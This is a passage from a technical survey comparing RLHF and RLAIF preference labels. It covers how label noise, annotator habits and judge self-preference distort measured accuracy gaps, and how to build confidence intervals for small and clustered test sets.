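They then changed the recipe for Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The original recipe used GPT-4o to score responses from several strong models. The new one kept the prompts and the starting checkpoint but used no labeller. Instead, the response of a 3-billion-parameter model was always marked as better than that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting model performed as well as Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks. This is strong evidence that preference training doesn't need a strong labeller, but it reveals little about the effect of the labels alone because the responses changed too.

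*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports a similar result. On UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, DPO gave Mistral 7B AlpacaEval win rates of 9.37% and 16.77%, one of them adjusted for length. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone gave 0.27% and 1.74%. The paper suggests that those responses were not good enough to imitate. This fits the 2024 result, where fine-tuning caught up only when the answers came from a strong model.

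There is also some evidence that a model's judgements can be more useful as training data than its answers. In *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), models that learned to write critiques of answers did better than models fine-tuned on GPT-4o's answers. Using critiques from the weaker GPT-4o mini lowered the overall score by 4% but still beat ordinary fine-tuning. Critiques contain much more information than a preference label, so the result may not apply to RLAIF.

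### Equal labels, equal cost or the best system

A developer might object that this matching misses what matters in practice, because nobody deploys a set of labels on its own. Giving both sides the same number of labels removes the AI labeller's price advantage, and a competent team using an AI labeller would also use prompt selection and soft labels.

This is a fair objection, but it changes the question. An equal-labels comparison tests which labels improve the model more per pair. An equal-cost comparison tests which label source is the better use of a fixed budget. A best-system comparison tests which pipeline produces the best model when each team may use whatever works. All three questions are legitimate, and they can have different answers.

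Suppose a team has 10,000 human-labelled pairs (all numbers here are invented). Using AI labels for the same pairs might give an accuracy gap of +5 points. Spending the human-labelling budget on AI labels for 100,000 pairs might cut the gap to +1. A pipeline that used AI labels for most pairs and human labels for the hardest ones might score two points higher than the all-human one. These results are compatible, but it would be wrong to report the mixed pipeline's lead as evidence that AI labels are as accurate as human labels, or the +5 gap as evidence that AI labels are a poor use of money.

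A claim that AI and human labels are equally good requires everything else in the comparison to match as closely as possible. The Google study comes close, and its remaining mismatches are clear enough to discuss. The Constitutional AI results don't meet this standard, because the policies compared also differed in their starting point and labelling instructions.

An equal-cost claim must count every cost, and the AI side's costs include the thousands of human labels used to choose a labelling prompt and the computing needed to train on more pairs. How much extra labels improve accuracy depends on the learning curve. Sharma and colleagues add that labelling may not be the cheapest use of a strong model. A language model has to process both answers to choose between them, which can cost more than writing a single answer. An equal-cost study should therefore include a model fine-tuned on the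 labeller's answers.

Human and AI labels can be combined. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on both sets of summarization labels, but the resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. Xu and colleagues had more success by directing human effort to the AI labels most likely to be wrong. They trained a reward model on AI labels and looked for training pairs where its scores contradicted the label or only weakly supported it. People checked a selection of these labels, and the researchers then retrained the reward model and repeated the process.

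The hybrid pipeline, which used human corrections to AI labels, matched the accuracy of a fully human-labelled dataset on Anthropic's dialogue data and the Reddit summaries with 6–7% of the human labelling effort. Policies trained on the corrected labels outperformed those trained on all the human labels. This result may be more useful to a developer choosing a pipeline than knowing whether pure RLHF or pure RLAIF performs better. But it cannot show what the AI labels would have achieved alone, and the comparison is fair only if the all-human pipeline was tuned as much as the hybrid.

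## How the test labels shape the gap

Preference accuracy measures how often a model agrees with whoever labelled the test pairs. Every reference label must be right for it to equal the share of pairs on which the model picks the better response. Random labelling mistakes make the gap between RLHF and RLAIF look smaller than it is. Mistakes that consistently favour one model can make the worse model appear to be the better one.

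Both claims assume that one response in each pair is better, which isn't always true. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. For such pairs, "true quality" has to mean something like the choice most of the intended users would make after some thought.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Let a be a model's true accuracy and e the probability that a reference label is wrong. The model and the label match when both are right, which has probability a(1 − e), or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. With only two responses to choose from, two wrong choices are always the same choice. Adding the two cases gives

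measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

When two models face the same labels, the first e cancels in the subtraction:

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If 10% of the test labels are wrong, the accuracy gap shrinks by a fifth, and if half are wrong, the labels are no better than chance and the gap disappears.

The rate at which annotators agree gives an estimate of their error rate, e. Two annotators with the same error rate and independent errors agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². If they agree 75% of the time, e ≈ 0.146. A perfect model would then score about 85%, and a true gap of seven points would appear as about five, because label errors multiply the gap by 1 − 2e ≈ 0.707.

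An agreement rate of 75% is realistic. For the summarization data, Lee and colleagues cite a range of 73–77% from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced the data. The 77% is how often hired labellers agreed with the researchers, and the 73% is how often the researchers agreed with one another. In the training data, labellers agreed with one another on 72% of comparisons. If agreement is between 72% and 77%, a true gap of seven points would appear as a gap of 4.6 to 5.1 points.

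Lee and colleagues use the same range to argue that their AI labeller's 78.0% agreement is good in absolute terms. But they measured the 78.0% only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, whereas the human figures were not filtered by confidence. The comparison therefore makes the AI labeller look better than it should.

Random label errors also make a small test set effectively smaller. They change which model is scored as correct when the two disagree, but not which pairs they disagree on. The sampling error of the gap stays about the same while the gap shrinks to 0.707 times its true size, so detecting it takes about twice as many pairs.

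Random label errors do less harm in training than in testing. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, and most of the resulting reward models kept over 90% of their peak accuracy. The flips mainly pulled the models' preference probabilities towards 50% without reversing them. If 30% of the test labels were wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 80% would score 62%.

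### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if label errors are unrelated to whether a model is right, and a label is equally likely to be wrong whichever response is better. Estimating e from agreement also assumes that annotators err independently and at the same rate on every pair.

Real pairs differ in difficulty. In the summarization data, agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. In an extreme, invented case, annotators always label half the pairs correctly and flip a coin on the other half. Two annotators would still agree 75% of the time, but the average error rate would be 25%, so a perfect model would score 75% instead of the 85% expected if every pair had the same error rate. The measured scores would show the full gap between two models if it came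 entirely from the clear pairs, and no gap if it came entirely from the unclear ones.

Annotators can also make the same mistake for the same reason. Two people who favour long answers will agree on a long, bad one, and their agreement counts as evidence of reliable labels. Both problems make the estimated error rate too low, so the 14.6% is better read as a lower bound.

### How a shared habit can reverse the gap

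In this example with invented numbers, the annotators who labelled a test set habitually choose the longer response. On 90% of pairs the longer response is also the better one, so the labels are correct, and both models match them 78% of the time. On the other 10%, the shorter response is better but the labels still favour the longer one. The RLHF model, which learned from people with the same habit, chooses the longer response on 60% of these pairs, while the RLAIF model does so on 30%.

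| | RLHF model | RLAIF model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct where habit and quality agree (90% of pairs) | 78% | 78% | 0 |
| Follows the habit where they conflict (10% of pairs) | 60% | 30% | +30 |
| Measured accuracy | 76.2% | 73.2% | +3.0 |
| Accuracy against true quality | 74.2% | 77.2% | −3.0 |

The RLHF model's measured accuracy is 0.9 × 78% + 0.1 × 60% = 76.2%. Its accuracy against true quality is 0.9 × 78% + 0.1 × 40% = 74.2%, because it is right on the 40% of conflicting pairs where it ignores the habit. The same calculations for the RLAIF model give a measured accuracy of 73.2% and an accuracy against true quality of 77.2%. RLHF therefore appears to lead by three points, although it is three points behind on true quality.

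In this example, one label in ten is wrong. If the same number of errors had been random, the true gap of −3.0 would have appeared as −2.4, which still has the right sign. More generally, a habit adds to the gap twice the share of conflicting pairs multiplied by the difference in how often the two models follow the habit on those pairs. Here that is 2 × 0.1 × 30 = 6 points, which turns −3 into +3.

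On a test set of 200 pairs, the whole measured lead would come from six of the 20 conflicting pairs. Checking agreement between annotators would not reveal this, because annotators who always followed the habit would agree on every pair.

### Why test labels favour the model trained on the same source

Under the random-error formula, the Google study's measured summarization gap of 5.1 points would imply a true gap of about 7.2. That correction would be a mistake if the human-trained reward model had learned some of the annotators' errors, because repeating those errors would raise its accuracy against the test labels. Lee and colleagues expected the human-trained model to have this advantage.

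*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* directly tests how large this advantage can be. The OpenAI researchers divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4 ± 0.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy. Even if the ± figures are standard errors, the 2.8-point drop is nearly three times its own standard error.

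A model trained on AI labels has no such familiarity, so testing on labels from the training annotators could add nearly three points to RLHF's lead. That is more than the 2.4-point gap on harmless dialogue in the Google study and over half of the gap on summarization. The tasks and annotators were different, so this is only a rough guide. The true effect may be larger, because the group left out came from the same screened workforce and shared any habits that hiring, training and instructions had produced.

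AI reference labels can instead favour RLAIF. If the same model labels both the training and test pairs, the RLAIF reward model can score higher by reproducing that model's biases. Using a different model to label the test pairs reduces this problem only if the two models are different enough.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a related bias in win rates. They trained "student" versions of the same small model on data from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, then had these large models judge the students. The leakage score is calculated for two judges and their students. For each student, it takes the percentage by which the win rate from the student's own judge exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student, then averages the two percentages. If the students were equally good, a score of 10% would mean that each judge gave its own student a 55%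 win rate and the other judge gave that student 45%.

When the students imitated responses from GPT-4o or Gemini, the leakage score was 23.6%. The experiment closest to RLAIF started from a model fine-tuned on human-written answers. GPT-4o and Gemini each chose between pairs of its responses, and DPO trained one student on each judge's choices. The leakage score was 5.2%, which for equally good students corresponds to a difference of about five points between the two judges. This is much smaller than with imitation but still larger than most of the differences in win rate between RLHF and RLAIF.

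Leakage depends on the models involved. In the imitation experiments, the GPT-4o and Llama pairing showed almost none. Judges from the same series as the data generators produced a leakage score of 8.9%, and more distant members of the same families produced 2.8%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' responses, so asking a judge whether it is biased would not show whether it is. Style explained part of the leakage. Rewriting the responses to remove it roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini models, from 17.5% to 9.0%.

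### Human and AI judgements differ, and human ones can be unstable

Differences between people and AI judges are partly systematic. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model an AI judge's underlying score for a response as

AI score = β × human score + γ × features

where the features can include length, sentiment or creativity. A nonzero γ for length means that length shifts the AI judge's score by more or less than the human score would predict. The researchers fitted the model to six AI judges on two benchmarks and found systematic gaps. Correcting for these gaps with a small set of human labels brought the judges closer to people.

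In this model, the human score is a point of comparison, not a measure of true quality. Maia Polo and colleagues note that a difference between the AI and human scores may reflect a bias in the AI judge, in the people, or in neither. If people share an AI judge's preference for some feature, removing that preference from the judge can increase its disagreement with them. Correcting AI test labels with this model therefore brings them closer to human labels, including any human biases, and could restore RLHF's advantage.

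Human judgements are also less settled than a single label suggests. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets in which people rated prompts or responses from 0 to 100. When the same annotator rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, and in 35.7% of pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

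These figures don't convert into an error rate for preference pairs. Someone whose ratings drift by 20 points may still choose the better of two responses every time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences where the difference in quality is clear. The PluriHarms figure also comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half, which is more worrying for a test set than random inconsistency would be. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of this filtering, but the results section reports it as the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about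 half as much.

Part of this pattern might come from the rating scale. A careless rating of a prompt that deserves 90 has far more room to be too low than too high, so carelessness alone would make ratings look permissive if most of the prompts were harmful. Whatever the cause, errors that lean towards permissiveness are not symmetric, so the factor of 1 − 2e may not apply to harmlessness labels. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, which rules out simple screening in advance.

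Annotators' beliefs about a system can also affect their labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. The paper illustrates this with paths an agent might take rather than written responses, so the size of the effect on text is unknown.

### Which remedies help

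The simplest remedy for training and test labels that share a source is to have new annotators relabel the test set. Relabelling 200 test pairs costs much less than labelling tens of thousands of training pairs, and it removes the advantage a model gains from having learned particular annotators' quirks. The new labels need not be noisier. In the InstructGPT project, a separate group who had produced no training data and taken no screening test agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training labellers. However, new annotators given the same instructions may share the old group's habits, especially common ones such as a preference for long answers.

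If the test labels come from an AI judge, it should belong to a different model family from the training labeller. Li and colleagues tried to correct judges that favoured their own students. Prompting did not help, but calibration on a separate set of examples reduced their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3. Scoring both models against fresh human labels and against an unrelated AI judge would be more informative still. If RLHF leads on one set and RLAIF on the other, the sign of the gap depends on the source of the test labels.

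#### Several votes per pair

Majority voting reduces label error when annotators err independently. If each annotator is wrong on 14.6% of pairs, the majority of three is wrong on 5.8%, and a true gap of seven points appears as 6.2 points instead of the five seen with one annotator. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that taking the most common label from three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the 78% expected if errors were independent and any two people agreed 72% of the time. However, the researchers had trained the labellers, and this comparison cannot detect errors that both groups shared.

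Theory supports voting under similar conditions. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives an upper bound on the majority vote's error that falls exponentially as the number of votes grows. In experiments with artificial errors in image labels, *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) found that voting greatly reduced the error rate when individual annotators were mostly right.

Majority voting makes labels less accurate on pairs that annotators usually get wrong. If each annotator independently follows a bad habit on 70% of the pairs where it conflicts with the correct label, a single label on those pairs is wrong 70% of the time and a majority vote of three is wrong 78% of the time.

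Collecting extra votes per pair may also be a poor use of the budget. With 600 labels, a researcher could collect three votes on each of 200 pairs or one vote on each of 600. The ability to detect a gap under random error depends on the number of pairs times (1 − 2e)², where e is the label error rate. This product is about 156 for the first plan and 300 for the second, so more pairs are better unless suitable prompts are scarce or the researcher needs to know which pairs are contested.

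#### Experts and checkable answers

Experts help most when a response can sound good but be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists expert labels and fact-checking as remedies for annotators' tendency to prefer fluent but wrong responses, and Lee and colleagues recommend trained experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment. Expertise is less useful for matters of taste. The OpenAI researchers knew their summarization task well but agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Their agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they discussed, but the formula for e can't use that figure because labels produced by discussion are no longer independent.

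Some tasks need no judge, because a program can check the answer to a maths problem or run tests on code. This removes most label error and any advantage from a shared source. In experiments by Li and colleagues, judges favoured their own student models least on mathematical questions. The researchers write in one sentence that objective questions suffer more, but this contradicts the rest of their analysis and is probably a slip. However, tasks with checkable answers leave out qualities such as tone, tact and caution.

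#### Reporting accuracy by level of agreement

A researcher who has several votes per pair can report the gap separately for unanimous and split pairs. If three annotators each made independent errors on 14.6% of pairs, they would be unanimous on about 125 of 200 pairs, and only 0.5% of those labels would be wrong. On the other 75 pairs, the majority would be wrong 14.6% of the time, no better than a single annotator. A gap that appears only on the split pairs is more likely to reflect differences in taste than one that appears on the unanimous pairs.

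Both groups are small, however. An accuracy of 75% on 75 pairs has a standard error of five percentage points, so differences between the groups will often be noise. Unanimous pairs also tend to be easy, so accuracy on them is not comparable with accuracy on a full test set. Papers that report the split should also give the results for all pairs.

Human annotators, not AI models, should decide which pairs count as contested. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning training data, and one of the best was to remove pairs where most of a committee of six reward models disagreed with the label. Filtering a test set this way would delete the pairs on which people and AI models differ most, and with them much of the evidence about whether training on human labels produces different models from training on AI labels.

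## Confidence intervals for one accuracy on a small test set

A measured accuracy of 75% on 200 independent pairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 81%, and the usual formulas differ by only about half a point at either end. The choice of formula matters more on smaller test sets and for accuracies close to 100%. Treating related pairs as independent is often a bigger mistake than choosing a poor formula, and can make the interval much too narrow on a test set of any size.

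### How wide the interval is

As before, the simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured accuracy p̂, with a standard error of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) on n pairs. This interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that an average of many independent results approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Statisticians call it the normal-approximation or Wald interval. At 75% accuracy it has these half-widths:

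| Test pairs | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12.0 points |
| 100 | 8.5 points |
| 200 | 6.0 points |
| 500 | 3.8 points |
| 2,000 | 1.9 points |

The half-width of the interval depends little on the exact accuracy in the range that matters here. On 200 pairs, it is 6.4 points at 70% accuracy and 5.5 points at 80%. Narrowing it to one point at 75% accuracy would take about 7,200 pairs.

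The interval accounts only for the random choice of pairs in the test set. It does not include the change in accuracy that retraining the model could cause, and the accuracy gap between two models requires a separate interval.

### Where the normal approximation fails

If a model gets all 20 pairs in a test set right, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. With 19 right, the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%, although accuracy can't exceed 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. Neither fault is likely for a reward model of ordinary quality. At 75% accuracy, the upper bound passes 100% only on test sets of fewer than 12 pairs.

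Low coverage is harder to notice. The formula estimates the standard error from the measured accuracy, so a lucky test set produces both a high accuracy and a small standard error. If the true accuracy is 75% and a model gets 83 of 100 pairs right, the interval is 75.6% to 90.4%, which excludes the true accuracy. An equally unlucky result of 67 gives a wider interval that includes it. Under the binomial distribution for 100 pairs, the interval lies entirely above the true 75% in 3.8% of test sets and entirely below it in 1.6%, so its coverage is 94.6%. When the interval misses, it usually overstates the model's accuracy.

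Coverage also jumps as the true accuracy changes, because the number of correct pairs must be a whole number. On 200 pairs, the normal interval covers a true accuracy of 75.0% in 93.7% of test sets and a true accuracy of 75.1% in 95.0%. Almost all of the difference comes from test sets with exactly 161 correct pairs, where the interval's lower bound is 75.01%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) calls the interval's coverage "particularly erratic" and advises against using it in general. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that on 20 items the interval's coverage averages 85.1% and falls almost to zero for the most extreme proportions.

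### Three alternatives

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error differently. It includes every candidate accuracy p for which the measured accuracy is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Solving for p gives

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 70 correct out of 100, the Wilson interval is (0.7192 ± 0.0918)/1.0384, or 60.4% to 78.1%. Its centre is slightly closer to 50% than the measured 70% is. A perfect score on 20 pairs gives 83.9% to 100%, and the lucky result of 83 out of 100 gives 74.5% to 89.1%, which includes the true accuracy of 75%. A version that is easy to calculate by hand adds two correct and two incorrect pairs to the data, then applies the normal formula. This changes 70 out of 100 to 72 out of 104 and also gives 60.4% to 78.1%.

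The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If k pairs are correct, the lower bound is the accuracy at which a result of k or more would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper bound is the accuracy at which k or fewer would. Both are quantiles of the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

lower bound = 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper bound = 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

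For 70 out of 100 these are 60.0% and 78.8%.

The third alternative is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each accuracy was before the test, and updates it with the results. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). The middle 95% of the posterior is a credible interval. For 70 correct answers out of 100, it is 60.4% to 78.1%.

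| Method | 70 of 100 correct | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 61.0–79.0% | Approaches 95% as the test set grows |
| Wilson | 60.4–78.1% | Close to 95% on average, sometimes lower |
| Clopper-Pearson | 60.0–78.8% | At least 95% for every true accuracy |
| Beta posterior | 60.4–78.1% | Averages 95% if all true accuracies are equally likely |

*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) explains that no ordinary interval can have exactly 95% coverage for every true accuracy, because the data are whole-number counts. The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never falls below 95%, so the interval is usually wider than necessary. It suits a safety threshold, where falling short of the stated coverage would be worse than a wide interval. The Wilson interval is a better default for most other purposes. *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) compares the methods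 on 100 items and finds that the normal interval has a larger maximum width than Wilson's, even though its coverage is lower.

The Wilson confidence interval and the Beta interval agree to a tenth of a point in this example, but only the Beta posterior gives probabilities for the true accuracy. Given the prior and the data, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying between 60.4% and 78.1%, and about an 84% probability of being above 65%.

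The Bayesian statement requires choosing a prior. A uniform prior treats accuracies of 5% and 75% as equally plausible, though people who work with reward models would consider 75% far more plausible. Bowyer and colleagues note that a better-informed prior can tighten the interval, but that reliable information for choosing one is seldom available. With 100 pairs, the choice among the standard vague priors matters little. Replacing the uniform prior with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), moves each end of the example interval by about 0.2 percentage points.

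Credible intervals can exclude the observed accuracy when the result is very extreme. After 20 correct out of 20, for example, the middle 95% of the Beta posterior ends at 99.9%. Software often sets the upper bound to 100% after a perfect score, a convention that *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) includes in its description of the Jeffreys method. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) finds that the Jeffreys interval has the average coverage closest to the stated level, but zero coverage for some combinations of sample size and true proportion. The Wilson interval contains the true proportion slightly too often on average, but its coverage never drops to zero.

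### When the choice of formula matters

Evaluation researchers disagree about whether the normal interval is good enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model tests with many questions and recommends reporting a standard error next to every score. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. He suggests that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, although his worked examples include a coding test with 164.

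Bowyer and colleagues replied that many tests are much smaller than that. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. They repeated this with five random seeds. The 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time on 100 items, and less often on smaller sets. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% at every size.

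The bootstrap also did poorly. It draws new test sets of the same size from the original results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the resampled accuracies. Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 such sets each time, but resampling adds no information to a small test set. If every pair is correct, every resampled set is also 100% correct and the interval has zero width. For 70 correct out of 100, the bootstrap gives 61% to 79%, nearly the same as the normal formula, because both estimate the spread from the measured accuracy.

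One limit on applying the simulation's results to reward models is that it favored the Bayesian method over the Wilson interval. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior, which guarantees correct coverage on average. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the credible intervals were too wide on small test sets, though this problem shrank quickly as the sets grew.

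The other is that many of the simulated accuracies were close to 0 or 100%, where the normal interval does worst. For accuracies near 75% it does much better:

| Test pairs | Normal interval, 75% correct | Wilson interval, 75% correct | Normal coverage | Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56.0–94.0% | 53.1–88.8% | 89.5% | 93.5% |
| 100 | 66.5–83.5% | 65.7–82.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 200 | 69.0–81.0% | 68.6–80.5% | 93.7% | 95.9% |

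The coverage columns are exact binomial calculations for a true accuracy of 75.0%. The choice between the normal and Wilson intervals matters a good deal on 20 pairs, where their upper bounds differ by five points. The bounds differ by about one point on 100 pairs and half a point on 200, so a published normal interval for 75% accuracy on 200 pairs doesn't need recalculating. Someone computing a new interval may as well use Wilson, which takes no extra effort and avoids having to decide whether the test set is large enough for the normal interval.

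Arawjo (2026) gives the most detailed later reply in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. He tested interval methods on synthetic data and on small subsets of real benchmarks, treating the score on the full benchmark as the true value. He recommends the Wilson interval for a single accuracy on 15 to 100 items and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 items.

Bootstrap intervals were overconfident nearly everywhere in Arawjo's simulations. For the difference between two models scored right or wrong on the same items, no bootstrap method reached the stated coverage even at 100 items. In his invented data for single accuracies, seven of the 12 success rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, so that evidence also comes mostly from extreme accuracies. Arawjo criticises Miller's approach as unrealistic for small custom tests. He also criticises a Bayesian method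 from Bowyer and colleagues, but that method compares two models on the same items and is not the Beta interval for a single accuracy.

### Pairs that are not independent

All these formulas assume independent pairs, and several pairs from the same prompt are not independent. Such a group of related pairs is a cluster. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a correction for results that rise and fall together:

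SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − p̂)(sⱼ − p̂)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, and s is 1 for a correct pair and 0 for an incorrect one. The sum runs over every ordered combination of two different pairs from the same cluster. At 75% accuracy, a combination of two incorrect pairs adds 0.5625 to the sum, two correct pairs add 0.0625, and one of each subtracts 0.1875. If the pairs are independent, these contributions average to zero.

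In an invented test set, 100 prompts have two pairs each. The model gets both pairs right on 64 prompts, both wrong on 14, and one right on the other 22. That makes 150 correct out of 200, or 75%. Each combination counts twice, once in each order, so the sum is

2 × (64 × 0.0625 + 14 × 0.5625 − 22 × 0.1875) = 15.5

Dividing by 200² and adding SE₀² gives a variance of 0.001325, which raises the standard error from 3.1 to 3.6 points and the half-width of the interval from 6.0 to 7.1 points.

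When all clusters have the same size m, there is a shorter route. Let r be the correlation between the results of two pairs in the same cluster. The squared standard error then grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

In the example, r is 0.41, so the design effect is 1.41. Dividing 200 by 1.41 gives an effective sample size of about 142 independent pairs. With that sample size, the Wilson formula gives a rough interval of 67.3% to 81.4%.

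Larger clusters widen the interval more. Ranking four responses to a prompt produces six pairs, so about 33 prompts are enough to fill a test set of 200. If r were 0.3 (an invented value), the design effect would be 2.5 and the effective sample size 80. The half-width would then be 9.5 points, wider than for 100 independent pairs. Switching from the normal to the Wilson formula on 200 pairs moves the bounds by only half a point, so the number of prompts is a more useful first check on a published interval than the choice of formula.

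Miller's measurements on real tests show how much the correlation can vary. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, while MGSM has the same math problems in several languages. The last column follows from squaring his ratios.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
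| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

For MGSM, with ten questions per cluster, the implied r is 0.28. None of these tests uses preference pairs, so the figures are only a guide to what is possible. *evalci* (2026) presents a software package built on Miller's formulas. It attributes the threefold increase to repeated sampling of the same item, but in Miller's data the increase comes from questions that share a passage.

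The clustered standard error can be unreliable on small test sets. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on it contained the true accuracy much less often than stated. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own accuracy came close to the stated coverage across test set sizes. However, the correlation within their simulated clusters was unusually strong. They set r to 1/(1 + d), where d is a random number that averages one, which puts r above 0.5 in about 63% of cases. The shortfall in coverage should be smaller when the correlation is weaker. If prompts are plentiful, using one pair from each is a simpler way to avoid the problem.

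Several votes on the same pair are also a cluster. Suppose three annotators vote on each of 200 pairs, any two of them agree 75% of the time, and the model matches 75% of the votes (invented figures). Treating the 600 votes as independent gives a half-width of 3.5 points. But the results for two votes on the same pair, meaning whether the model matches each vote, have a correlation of 0.33, so the design effect is 1.67 and the correct half-width is 4.5 points. The easiest correct method is to average the three results for each pair and compute the standard error from the 200 averages. Even unlimited votes per pair would leave a half-width of 3.5 points, because the test set would still have only 200 pairs.

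### Adding AI labels to narrow the interval

Extra pairs with AI labels are cheap, but simply adding them to the human-labelled ones would replace part of the human standard with the AI judge's. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference instead. It calculates accuracy from the AI labels on all the pairs, then corrects the result using a random subset that also has human labels. The interval is still about agreement with people. The number of human labels that would give the same precision without any AI labels is roughly

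h / (1 − ρ²(1 − h/N))

where h is the number of pairs with human labels and N is the total. The correlation ρ is between two results for each pair: whether the model matches the human label, and whether it matches the AI label. Arawjo suggests that the method is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and that a judge with ρ² below 0.2 is too poor to use.

If 200 of 1,000 pairs have human labels, a ρ² of 0.4 gives the same precision as about 294 human labels alone, and the half-width falls from 6.0 to 4.9 points. For a model that scores 75% against both sets of labels, ρ² reaches 0.4 only when the AI and human labels agree on about 86% of pairs. Lee and colleagues reported 78% agreement for their best summarisation labeller. At that level, ρ² is 0.17, so the precision would match that of about 232 human labels, and the half-width would shrink by less than half a point.

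## What overlapping intervals show about a difference

Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two models are equally good, and they don't rule out a significant gap between their accuracies. Readers often draw both conclusions, and *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists both as errors. Each interval describes the uncertainty in one accuracy, but whether RLHF really leads RLAIF depends on the uncertainty in the gap, which has its own standard error. If both models rank the same test pairs, as they usually do, that standard error can't be calculated from the two intervals alone.

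### Why a significant gap can have overlapping intervals

Suppose a researcher tests two reward models on separate sets of pairs, and the accuracies have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂. Each 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors from its accuracy, so the intervals stop overlapping only when

gap > 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂)

The usual test of a difference has a lower threshold. The variances of independent estimates add, so the standard error of the gap is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and the gap is significant at the 5% level when

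gap > 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The first threshold is always higher, because (SE₁ + SE₂)² exceeds SE₁² + SE₂² by 2 × SE₁ × SE₂. Requiring the intervals to separate allows for one accuracy being too high by its full margin of error while the other is too low by its full margin, which is rare when the test sets are independent.

With equal standard errors, the intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 3.92 standard errors, but the difference is already significant at 2.77. For two separate sets of 200 pairs and accuracies near 75%, those thresholds are 12.0 and 8.5 points. Any gap between 8.5 and 12 points is significant even though the intervals overlap.

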